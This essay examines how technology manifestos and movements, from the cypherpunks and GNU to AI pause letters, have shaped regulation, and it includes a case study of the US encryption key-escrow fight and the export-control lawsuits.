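# How technology manifestos and ideological movements have shaped the regulation of new technologies

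## What manifestos and movements are, and how to judge their influence

A technology manifesto is a short public text that states a group's beliefs about a technology and calls for action. Since the 1970s scientists, programmers, investors and campaigners have published such texts about genetic engineering, software, encryption, the internet, digital money and artificial intelligence. Only some have the word "manifesto" in the title; open letters and declarations count as well. Movements have grown up around many of them. A movement here means people and organisations who share such beliefs and act on them over years, with or without a formal body. Over the same period governments wrote many rules for these technologies and declined to write others. Members of the movements have often claimed the credit, and their opponents have often blamed them. Judging how much credit or blame they deserve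 requires working out what caused these decisions, which is harder than the memoirs suggest.

A manifesto differs from a lobbying paper mainly in its intended readers. A lobbying paper is written for officials who have a decision to make, and it proposes a specific change to a specific text, usually on behalf of an organisation that stands to gain. A manifesto addresses the public and argues from principle that readers should change their own conduct as well as the law. A technical proposal describes a design, which readers can adopt even if they dislike the author's politics.

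Real texts mix these kinds. In *The GNU Manifesto*, the programmer Richard Stallman (1985) stated his principles, but he also listed the finished parts of a complete operating system (a compiler, a text editor, around 35 utilities) and asked for time, money, programs and equipment to help build the rest. He meant to give the system away to everyone who could use it. The Bitcoin paper of 2008 is a more extreme case, a technical proposal that serves as a manifesto only because a movement took it up as one.

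Movements also overlap with lobbies. Andrews and Edwards report that scholars typically define interest groups broadly enough to include any voluntary association outside the political system that tries to influence government. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) defines political movements much more narrowly, as those that mobilise ordinary citizens who lack power. It excludes business and professional bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have a place in politics. Several technology movements would not meet this definition. The cypherpunks, a network formed in 1992 that promoted strong encryption as a defence against the state, were few and highly skilled, and a venture capitalist wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The broader definition includes such groups, but what sociologists have learned from mass movements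 may not apply to a mailing list of engineers.

| Year | Text | Author | What it demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Letter on recombinant DNA | Paul Berg and fellow scientists | Scientists should put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the hazards |
| 1985 | *The GNU Manifesto* | Richard Stallman | Programmers should help to build a free replacement for the Unix operating system |
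| 1988 | *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* | Timothy May | Individuals should use cryptography to deal with one another beyond the state's reach |
| 1993 | *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* | Eric Hughes | Programmers should write and publish privacy software, whatever regulators think of it |
| 1996 | *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* | John Perry Barlow | Governments should leave the internet to govern itself |
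| 1998 | Wingspread statement on precaution | A conference of scientists, lawyers and activists | Authorities should act on threats to health or nature before proof is complete |
| 2008 | The Bitcoin paper | Satoshi Nakamoto (a pseudonym) | No demand on government; it proposed electronic cash that needs no bank |
| 2023 | AI pause letter | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
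| 2023 | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Marc Andreessen | Society should speed technology up and reject precaution |
| 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

### Three kinds of outcome

About half of these texts ask little or nothing of a legislature, so counting statutes would miss much of what their authors wanted. Laws, funding and engineering norms each need separate attention.

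A movement's influence on law can appear in statutes, regulations and court rulings, and also in bills that fail. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, relays a useful distinction between proactive effects, where a movement wins a new advantage, and reactive effects, where it prevents a new disadvantage. Movements that want the state to keep out of a technology seek reactive effects almost by definition, and these are easy to overlook because a defeated proposal leaves no statute. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping a bill's content, passing it and carrying it out. They report that protest has the most effect at the agenda stage, so a movement may get its issue considered without getting the law it wants.

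Funding covers public grants and private donations, along with any conditions the giver attaches. An engineering norm is a standard or habit that engineers follow without a law requiring it. The 1974 letter was an attempt to set a similar norm among biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the voluntary halt it called for, although many protested.

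Researchers know least about norms. Amenta and Polletta (2019), in *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements*, argue that the most important effects of movements are often cultural. Yet when Giugni (2008) reviewed the research again in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, a decade after his first review, scholars still studied policy more than any other outcome. He had earlier attributed this partly to a belief that policy change is easier to measure, which is probably true. Evidence about engineers' habits is therefore thinner, but that doesn't mean the habits matter less.

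### Counterfactual influence

A movement's counterfactual influence on an outcome is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the movement. Amenta and colleagues apply the same standard to benefits from the state, holding that a movement had an impact if the benefit would not have appeared without the movement or its actions.

Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing without a movement's campaign and a 30% chance with it. If the bill passes and the movement claims to have won the law, the chance that its campaign made the difference is one in three. Of 100 such bills, 30 would pass with the campaign, and 20 of those would have passed without it (assuming that campaigning never sinks a bill that would otherwise have passed). The campaign adds the same ten percentage points even if the bill fails, but then people are less likely to write about its influence.

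When two causes work only in combination, the credit claimed for each can add up to more than their total effect. Suppose a regulation that a movement wants has a 20% chance of being adopted. The chance stays at 20% if either the movement or an industry ally (companies whose commercial interests match the movement's demand) campaigns alone, but rises to 30% if both do. Each can truthfully say that it added ten percentage points, because the chance would have stayed at 20% without it, but together they added only ten.

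A campaign can also hurt its own cause, because the bold demands typical of manifestos may attract supporters but frighten legislators. The Townsend Plan, an American pension movement of the 1930s, quickly gained almost a million members by promising $200 a month to the elderly. According to Amenta and colleagues, its opponents then used the $200 figure to turn the public against the more modest bill that the movement was sponsoring.

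The 20% baseline is hard to establish because no one can observe what would have happened without the campaign. A historian has to estimate it from forecasts made at the time, from similar bills elsewhere, or from what officials had drafted before the campaign began. The estimate will be rough, but it is still better than the usual alternative of treating the baseline as zero.

### Three common mistakes

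The most common mistake is to assume that a movement caused a change because the change followed its demands. In 1995 the oil company Shell announced plans to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused rig in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, German drivers avoided Shell's stations, sales fell, and the company gave up the plan. Even in a case that looks this clear, Giugni argues, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, caused Shell to back down.

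The sociologist Charles Tilly's scheme for judging a movement's influence uses three overlapping circles: everything the movement claimed, everything its actions caused, and everything that outside events caused. Some changes satisfy a movement's claims but result entirely from outside events. Amenta and colleagues give the example of American affirmative action, which they take from the sociologist John Skrentny. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from Labor Department rules that the organisations representing them had made little effort to obtain, while white ethnic groups sought the same benefits and failed.

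Participants' memoirs can mislead in a different way, by overstating a movement's influence. People who took part know what they did and when, but they seldom know what officials had already decided, and the people who write memoirs are more often those who think they won. Participants may also disagree about the outcome; Giugni notes that some may judge an action a success that others judge a failure. Scholars are not neutral either. Giugni remarks on the activist past of many of them, and *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* describes researchers as usually coming to the field tacitly assuming that movements matter. Memoirs are still good sources for dates, names and meetings, which a historian can check against an agency's own papers.

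Researchers also tend to study famous movements. Of the 54 movements and movement organisations in the articles that Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 31 belonged to five of the six families that *The New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Only 3 of 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 for the rest, counting one negative result. A reader who knew only the first group would think that movements normally have influence.

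### What the reviews conclude

The early research that Giugni surveyed in 1998 was contradictory. The sociologist William Gamson had studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that the successful ones tended to be centralised, united and focused on a single issue. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that success depended on national crises, not on organisation or tactics. Violent strikes did worse than peaceful ones in Italy but better in France. Giugni argued that a tactic that works in one political system may fail in another, so the useful studies compare countries. His best-known example is Herbert Kitschelt's comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four Western democracies, which attributed their differing success largely to the political institutions they faced.

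Twelve years later, with much more evidence available, Amenta and colleagues examined 45 articles from 2001 to 2009. They found strong influence in 18 of the 54 cases and moderate influence in 20, about 70% together. In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect also depended on something else, most often which party held power. They consider it settled that the largest movements have affected some of the issues those movements cared about. They consider it unsettled how much movements matter compared with parties, courts, agencies and public opinion, because hardly anyone has compared them.

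Political scientists who study lobbies and movements have become more doubtful over time that advocacy changes policy. According to *Institutionalized Pluralism*, a 2002 survey by Paul Burstein and April Linton found a substantial effect on policy in most studies, especially where an organisation represented widely held views. For *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, Burstein (2019) collected every test of theories about advocacy published in 25 leading journals between 2000 and 2018. Nearly all of the 19 theories predicted that advocacy would change policy, and the theories' predictions fitted the data just over half the time. The tests rarely compared one theory with another. *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail to Affect Policy?* (Burstein 2020) adds that results probably depend on whether a study considers public opinion together with advocacy.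 This would be expected if a shift in opinion often produces both the movement and the law.

Climate Advocacy Lab's *Protest movements*, a summary for grant-makers, concludes that most protest movements achieve little and a small percentage achieve a great deal. If that is right, the average movement is a poor guide to the exceptional ones, and claims about any particular case have to rest on documents from that case.

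Research on technology is scarcer than one would expect from these totals. According to *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2020), social scientists study policy change through big, widely discussed issues such as welfare and discrimination, and seldom look at drug approval, patents or transport safety. Much technology regulation is more like drug approval than welfare. Amenta and colleagues report that scholars have also found policy especially hard to change where military matters or large sums of money are at stake. Encryption involved military matters, crypto-assets (tokens recorded on a shared digital ledger, such as Bitcoin) involve large sums of money, and advanced AI involves both.

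### Four tests

What survives from this literature is a set of checks that work on a single case, with or without statistics.

1. Timing. The movement must have acted before officials settled their plans, and the plans must have changed afterwards. A text that appeared after the decisive draft cannot have shaped it. Passing this test proves little, but failing it is close to fatal.

2. A traceable channel. Someone must have carried the movement's demand to the place where the decision happened. Amenta and colleagues say where to look in the case of a law: the agendas of political leaders, the content of proposals, the votes of key legislators, and the speed or manner of enforcement. For funding the equivalent is a grant and its terms, and for an engineering norm it is a standard, a software release or a laboratory's procedures.

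3. Rival causes. Industry money, a court ruling, a scandal or a change of government may explain the outcome just as well, and the four main explanations of why technology rules change disagree chiefly over which of these to put first. The best evidence comes from comparison, such as two countries with the same technology and similar pressures but only one strong movement.

4. Durability. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments usually withdraw concessions once unrest subsides, a thesis that Giugni reports as heavily disputed. A rule that outlasts the campaign, and preferably a change of government too, is a larger achievement than one that lapses within a year or two. Durability measures the size of an effect and says little about who caused it, since an industry that profits from a rule may keep it alive long after the movement has gone home.

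## Four explanations of why rules for new technologies change

Scholars and activists have defended four different views of the main reason officials change the rules for a technology. On the persuasion view, movements change rules by changing what officials, judges and the public believe. On the builders' view, movements change them by making tools that the old rules cannot control and that the law must then accept. On the interests view, rules follow the financial interests of affected industries, and ideology supplies the justification. On the institutions view, courts, expert bodies, agencies and shocks such as disasters determine the rules, and movements matter only through them. A movement would spend its time writing essays if it accepted the first view, writing software if it accepted the second, looking for a rich ally if it accepted the third, and hiring lawyers if it accepted the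 fourth.

### The persuasion view

When a new technology appears, officials have to decide what kind of thing it is. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of American encryption policy, observes that technology rules rest on some idea of what the technology does or what people use it for. Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used ciphers regularly, so American export rules treated cipher systems as military equipment and few people noticed. When banks and universities began to rely on computers, the same mathematics came to protect ordinary records. Whether officials think of encryption as a weapon or as a way to protect records affects which department regulates it, whether a company needs a licence to sell it abroad, and whose complaints count.

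According to the persuasion view, a company cannot tell what rule it wants until it has some idea of what the technology is for and who will buy it. In the early years, the people with the most definite ideas are often enthusiasts with nothing to sell. If their description becomes the usual one, companies and agencies will later work out their interests in terms the enthusiasts chose, and the movement will have shaped the rule before any lobby existed to resist it.

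Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) offers the best historical support. In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley wore computer punch cards round their necks to protest that the university was treating them as data. By the mid-1990s, many Americans saw networked computers as a means of personal liberation. Turner traces the change through a fairly small circle around Stewart Brand, which carried its ideas from the communes to the business press. Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 to supply people who were leaving the cities for communes. His readers distrusted party politics and hoped to change society by changing minds and sharing tools, and a small computer could be seen as such a tool. In 1985 Brand helped to start the WELL, an early online discussion service. Kevin Kelly, who had edited one of Brand's magazines, became executive editor of *Wired* when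 it launched in 1993.

A belief has to reach a legislature before it can change a law. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found three largely independent processes: officials notice problems, specialists circulate proposals, and the political mood shifts. Specialists work on their proposals for years, often before anyone has a problem for them to solve. Occasionally a crisis or an election briefly brings the three processes together, and officials turn to the proposals that are ready. An advocate with a finished proposal and an audience used to the idea can then succeed within months after being ignored for a decade.

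One objection to the persuasion view is that ideas spread when they suit somebody with money. The 1960s hope that computers would liberate people prospered while the hope for communal property did not, and only the first helped to sell anything. Defenders of the persuasion view can reply that the *Whole Earth Catalog* appeared several years before there was a personal computer industry, so a computer lobby cannot have invented its outlook. This is a good answer about where the idea came from but a weaker one about why it won, since an industry may promote whichever existing idea it can use.

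Kingdon's account also implies that manifestos have limited influence. He argued that a proposal survives among specialists only if they think it workable and compatible with their values, and most manifestos contain no proposal that an official could enact. Advocates can seldom create an opening for policy change, though they can prepare for one. The persuasion view is therefore more plausible as an explanation of how officials come to define a problem than of what a rule contains.

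### The builders' view

The cypherpunks avoided this difficulty by not asking officials for anything. Hughes (1993), in *A Cypherpunk’s Manifesto*, announced that "Cypherpunks write code" and that they did not much care who approved of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies will not give people privacy out of kindness, because they gain by sharing what they know. People who want privacy have to build it themselves.
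2. Nobody can destroy software that its authors have given away to everyone, or shut down a system that runs in enough places.
3. A law against cryptography reaches only as far as a country's border and the force behind the law.
4. Cryptography will therefore spread across the world, and anonymous payment systems with it, whatever any legislature decides.

John Gilmore, another central figure among the early cypherpunks, said in 1991 that he wanted a guarantee of privacy "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". *Cypherpunk*, a glossary article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, quotes him and describes the model for this strategy, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free message-encryption program that the programmer Philip Zimmermann released the same year. Zimmermann feared a draft surveillance bill that would have put back doors into private communications, and he wanted strong encryption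 to become so common that nobody could reverse it. Software also suited the cypherpunks because members of their mailing list, who ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists, could all use the same program even though they could never have agreed on a statute.

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, made the boldest forecast. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), he predicted that two people would soon be able to trade without learning each other's legal names, because their encrypted messages would pass through so many relays that no one could trace them. The state would then lose much of its power to tax and control transactions. May expected ten more years of faster computers to make the change "essentially unstoppable". He also conceded that many official worries were valid, and expected criminals to trade in national secrets and even assassinations.

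He was right about only some government powers. Foley describes how American police officials now complain of "going dark" because they can no longer read suspects' messages. But governments still collect taxes, largely because employers, land and shops are easy to find even when people encrypt their messages. The builders' view fits powers that depend on reading data better than those that depend on knowing where somebody works.

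Tools can also undermine rules without any manifesto. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle (1983) describes how microwave, satellite and computer technology overtook the wires on which the telephone company AT&T's legal monopoly rested. The rules kept the big telephone companies out of the new markets, even though their own inventions had helped to create them. As those markets came to offer more growth and profit than the protected business, demand for the monopoly weakened, and reform followed. This supports the builders' claim that inventions wear down rules. But Hughes had in mind technology that makes rules unenforceable, whereas here it changed what companies wanted, which supports the interests view.

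A more serious objection came from Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who agreed with the builders that software matters as much as law. In his 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that code itself regulates people, because it determines what they can do online, who can watch them and who can censor them. The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, pass data between networks without identifying the sender or examining the content, so governments found online conduct hard to police. Many people concluded that the internet was unregulable by nature, and Lessig thought no belief was more dangerous to liberty. Engineers could add layers on top of TCP/IP to identify users or rate content, and companies were already doing so without any government order because they wanted secure sales. Nadel, an American communications lawyer who reviewed Lessig's book on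 the subject, points out that when businesses make it easier to confirm who a buyer is, they unintentionally make other conduct easier to regulate.

Lessig's example was proof of age. A driver who shows a licence to the police also reveals a name and an address, because a paper card shows them all together. An online certificate could prove only that someone is an adult, or it could reveal everything else too. Programmers decide which, and their decision depends on market and legal incentives. If the state stays out, private interests make the choice. Lessig concluded that the public should have a say, which is almost the opposite of what Hughes wanted.

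Cypherpunks have a partial answer to this. An identity system works only where websites or networks require it, but two people with copies of PGP can exchange encrypted messages without anyone's permission. Companies can redesign the web without affecting either copy. But Hughes himself wrote that privacy extends only as far as the cooperation of one's fellows in society, and most people use whatever software came with their computer. The builders' argument is strong for a determined minority, but a state may well tolerate that minority if it can still regulate everyone else.

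### The interests view

Yandle's theory grew out of his time at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. When he joined in 1976, he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules on their own industries, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules. He concluded that firms often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors, new technology and losses. Regulators prefer simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce and don't anger legislators.

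Yandle named his theory after two groups that support the laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Sixteen years later, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* set the argument out more fully. Politicians need money for elections and a respectable reason for what they do. Profit-seekers can supply the money but cannot openly give their reason, so the respectable reason has to come from moral campaigners. A social regulation that lasts therefore needs both groups. The campaigners may care more about the broad principle than the details, while the profit-seekers care most about the clauses. Bootleggers would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, for example, because they want fewer sellers and just as many drinkers.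 Once the law is in place, they can rely on the Baptists to make sure it is enforced.

Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly equipment called scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because new plants could no longer avoid buying scrubbers by switching to cleaner western coal. Yandle also describes a case in which campaigners claimed credit for a company's decision. In 1998 Shell left a business coalition that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty, and Friends of the Earth announced that its hard work had paid off. Shell's chairman was meanwhile talking about developing the gas industry in countries that relied on coal. Gas producers stood to gain from the treaty, so Shell had a reason to leave even without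 a campaign.

These examples concern rules that restrict. Most technology movements of the 1990s wanted fewer rules, so the interests view needs a version in which the moral campaigners argue for liberty and the profit-seekers are the companies left unregulated. Two British media theorists, Barbrook and Cameron, offered one in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They argued that West Coast writers, hackers and capitalists had combined the hippies' love of freedom with free-market economics. This mixture appealed to what they called the "virtual class", well-paid programmers and designers on fixed-term contracts who enjoyed their independence but depended on the market. Their best evidence is that the industry's conduct didn't match its creed. Federal money paid for almost all of the internet's first twenty years, and when Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, California's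 libertarian computer capitalists joined a cartel sponsored by the US government. Interviewed by Schneider for *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook still described the ideology as a way to mobilise technical workers behind big corporations.

David Golumbia (2016), in *The Politics of Bitcoin*, extended the argument to digital money. He criticized cyberlibertarianism, which in its simplest form is the belief that governments should not regulate the internet. He argued that people of any politics can hold this belief because they unknowingly adopt the political right's definition of "freedom". If freedom means only the absence of government, then no amount of corporate power can threaten it. Golumbia drew on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had examined the 1994 manifesto "Cyberspace and the American Dream". Winner found that its authors used rights that make sense for individuals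 to defend enormous companies. Golumbia saw the same thing in Bitcoin. In VCU News' *VCU professor discusses ‘The Politics of Bitcoin’* (2016), he said that Wall Street investors, commercial banks and large Chinese collectives had great control over a currency that its promoters called democratic.

The problem with this explanation is that almost every rule benefits someone, so a historian who looks for a bootlegger will find one. Yandle's colleagues saw this early. In his introductory tribute in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), Richard McKenzie recalls that over coffee at Clemson University they kept asking what was wrong with an argument so "neat and settled". Barbrook and Cameron's account of the virtual class is a clever guess about people they had not studied. Barbrook told Schneider that they had been too busy setting up a master's course to do any research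 in the Bay Area, and had worked from books, magazines and the internet.

The problem is worse in Golumbia's later book, *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024). *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a very hostile review in Logos, lists some of the people and organisations he grouped together: Facebook, Google, the cypherpunks, the American Civil Liberties Union, Richard Stallman and Lessig himself. A label that covers both the companies and their critics cannot show whose interests prevailed.

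Yandle's version is easier to defend because a reader can check it against the statute. If established firms shaped the clauses, the law should be stricter for new plants than for old ones, exempt existing equipment, or require a particular device where a limit on pollution would have done. Dwight Lee, in a 2016 Econlib article, adds that moral campaigners have less direct effect on legislative details than profit-seekers do, which historians can also look for. Yandle never said that money was enough. He ended his 1983 essay by insisting that people and their ideas make a difference, and gave the example of Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board that regulated American airlines. But he denied that a moral argument could produce a lasting rule without a paying partner.

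### The institutions view

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas argued that when officials don't understand a problem well enough to know their own interests, they turn for advice to an "epistemic community". This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of testing claims, and a policy goal. Some of these experts then take government posts, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Haas had developed the idea partly by studying the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists influence tended to adopt stronger controls.

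This view also emphasises constraints other than expert advice. An agency can do only what its statutes allow, and courts can strike down its actions. Shocks determine when rules change. Yandle, for instance, lists an unexpected rise in energy prices among the causes of trucking and airline deregulation in the United States. Proponents of the institutions view conclude that a movement's demand becomes a rule only when a body with authority has its own reasons to adopt it, and that this body will reshape the demand to fit its powers and procedures.

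The dispute over cryptography research in the late 1970s is the strongest example of this view. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had enjoyed a near-monopoly of the subject. When academics began to publish on ciphers, the agency wanted to restrict what they published. According to Foley, no statute gave it that power, unlike the officials who controlled research on atomic weapons. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained in public that the government had too little power over the matter. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export regulations to publications was unconstitutional. A study group of more than twenty people from government, industry and universities then agreed, with one dissenter, that researchers could voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, although Inman had wanted a compulsory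 system. By 1982 researchers had submitted twenty-five papers without mishap.

A critic could use the same story to make the persuasion view's best objection, that the institutions view identifies who signed the decision but leaves out why they signed it. Foley writes that the cryptographers had first taken their case to the press, where they found wide support for free speech, and that the NSA could not easily resist a public outcry. The Justice Department might never have examined the question if nobody had complained. The experts were not neutral advisers either, since the people who understood ciphers were often those whose papers the NSA wanted to control.

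Its defenders can point out that institutions differ for reasons unrelated to any movement, and that results differ with them. In the comparison with atomic research, for example, the government was just as worried about secrets, but it had a statute and kept its controls. Herbert Kitschelt's comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four democracies is another example. Yandle gives a third from inside one agency. He cites research that found that the Federal Trade Commission's conduct followed the political make-up of the congressional committees that oversaw it. His own work suggested that its conduct also changed when presidents began to choose the commission's chairman, a job that had previously rotated among its members. Susan Dudley (2018), in an article also called *Bootleggers & Baptists*, draws on her experience in several administrations and finds that the moral arguments that succeed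 vary greatly from one administration to the next, which implies that an argument's quality cannot fully explain its success.

Explaining the cryptography case probably requires both views. The outcry was effective because the NSA's legal position was weak, though that weakness came to matter through the outcry. If a statute like the one for atomic weapons had covered cryptography, the academics might well have lost, even with the same arguments and newspaper support.

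### How to tell them apart

All four views can explain almost any victory after the event, because a successful movement usually has an appealing idea, a working technology, a wealthy backer and a favourable ruling. The views differ on what should happen when one of these is missing. If a movement wins a lasting rule against a united industry, that is evidence against the interests view. If a government suppresses a tool that people already use widely, that counts against the builders' view. Public opinion that shifts for years while the rule stays the same counts against the persuasion view, and an agency that reverses itself under pressure, with no change in its law, its members or the expert advice, counts against the institutions view.

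The timing test applies to companies as well as to movements. Companies that got involved only after officials made their decision benefited from it but cannot have helped the movement bring it about. If an industry was already asking for a change before the movement published anything, the movement may have added little beyond more persuasive language.

| View | Can a movement win without an industry ally? | Does the rule resemble the manifesto? | Does the gain last? |
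|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, if it defines the problem early and has a proposal ready when an opening comes | In its language and aims; the details come from whoever had a workable draft | As long as people go on describing the problem in the same way |
| Builders' | Yes, if enough people use the tool | Seldom; officials give up an old rule or work around the tool, and the manifesto's demands appear in the software | As long as people keep using the tool and nobody builds controls around it |
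| Interests | Rarely, and not for long | In its stated purpose; the clauses suit the ally | As long as the ally profits |
| Institutions | Yes, if a court, agency or expert body takes up the demand | Only loosely; the body fits the demand to its own powers and procedures | Until the law, the members or the expert consensus changes; court rulings usually outlast agency policies |

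## Encryption: who defeated the US plan to keep copies of the keys

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, under which Americans would have strong encryption and federal agencies would keep copies of the keys, which police could obtain with a court order. The administration had given up the plan by the end of 1997. In January 2000 it also gave up most of its export controls on encryption, which required a licence to send strong encryption abroad. Histories of the "Crypto Wars" often treat the two retreats as one victory, and the cypherpunks, the software industry and the civil-liberties lawyers all have supporters who credit them with it. Taking the retreats separately makes it easier to work out who did what.

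### Why public-key encryption worried the police

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher had to agree on a secret key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this. Each person makes a pair of linked keys and makes one of them public. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the matching private key will unscramble it. People who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret. A wiretap on their line picks up gibberish, and investigators cannot get the private key from a telephone company, because only its owner has it.

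How long an encrypted message stays secret depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken the same machine more than 5,000 years.

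The export rules applied only to foreign sales, but they weakened products at home too. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, explain how. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Engineers have to build encryption into a product from the start, so a company that wanted a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else had to develop two products that could still communicate with each other. Selling both would also have shown foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold only the weak version. As a result, the government for a long time had little need for a law against strong encryption inside the United States, and it never made a serious attempt to get one.

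### From secrecy orders to PGP

The NSA relied on export controls because it had failed to control research. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), an NSA employee warned the main engineers' institute in the late 1970s that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The group consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. Banisar's *Stopping Science* (1999) describes the agency's other attempts. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, which funded much academic research, that it had complete legal control over cryptography, but the foundation's lawyers disagreed. In 1978 it used patent law to place secrecy orders on two inventors outside government, then withdrew them as "mistakes" after the inventors went public.

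In the end, the agency got only a voluntary review of papers, which began in 1980 or 1981. The National Research Council found that the review did no lasting harm to academic work and led to only a few requests for changes. Researchers could ignore it without penalty, and Banisar, a privacy lawyer, wrote in 1999 that almost nobody without ties to the NSA still submitted papers.

Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, a year before the cypherpunks first met, so the movement did not produce its most famous tool. He said he would share the code only with Americans, but copies soon spread around the world, and exporting such software without a licence was a federal crime. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, note that US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, two months before the White House announced key escrow. They suspect that officials wanted to stop PGP, but have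 no document to prove it.

While the investigation was open, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government didn't object. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau think the book was one reason, because a prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why a university press could sell the code in a shop but Zimmermann could not put it on the internet.

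### The Clipper chip and its successors

The government's plan was prompted by a telephone AT&T announced in 1992 that would encrypt calls with DES. The NSA wanted an alternative before such phones reached a mass market, and on 16 April 1993 the White House presented the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA algorithm with 80-bit keys.

Clipper gave the police access in the following way:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each held half of it.
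2. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data along with the conversation. The block contained the key for that call, locked with the chip's permanent key.
3. Police with a court order could obtain both halves from the agencies, unlock the block and listen.
4. The chip at the other end checked the block and refused to work if it was invalid.

Almost all the written comments the government received were hostile, but it adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that the check in the fourth step was only 16 bits long. Because it had 65,536 possible values, a caller could generate random blocks until one passed. The two callers could then use Clipper's strong encryption, and the police could not get the key from the block.

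Blaze's discovery did not end the government's plan, though it may have been the "final death blow" to the chip, as Kehl and colleagues call it. The chip had few buyers in any case. In July 1996 the White House announced a new version of the plan, called "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the keys. In October, more than two years after Blaze's paper, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, with licences that came up for renewal every six months. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to work on it, which gave the government more corporate partners for its plan than it had ever had. Membership later passed fifty.

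### Three court cases and two expert reports

Opponents also went to court, arguing in three cases that requiring a licence to export encryption software amounted to requiring a licence to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution rarely allows.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules let people export hash functions, which check whether data has changed, but not encryption. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption system. After several years without permission to export it, he sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose founders included the cypherpunk John Gilmore. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and later held the State Department's rules unconstitutional. In November Clinton moved civilian encryption to the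 Commerce Department's list of goods with both civil and military uses. Patel found the new rules "even less friendly to speech" and ruled against them too, but the government got a stay while it appealed.

Phil Karn, an engineer and cypherpunk, was less successful. He asked to export a diskette of source code that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had already printed in a book. More than 1,500 copies of the book had sold abroad, yet the State Department classed the diskette as a defence article. A Washington judge dismissed Karn's case in March 1996 as a political question, and the Commerce Department refused him again in November 1997. The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a cypherpunk and law professor in Ohio who wanted to teach a simple encryption program to a class that included foreign students. According to Jarvis and Martin, he won a preliminary injunction in late 1996. A different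 judge ruled for the government in 1998.

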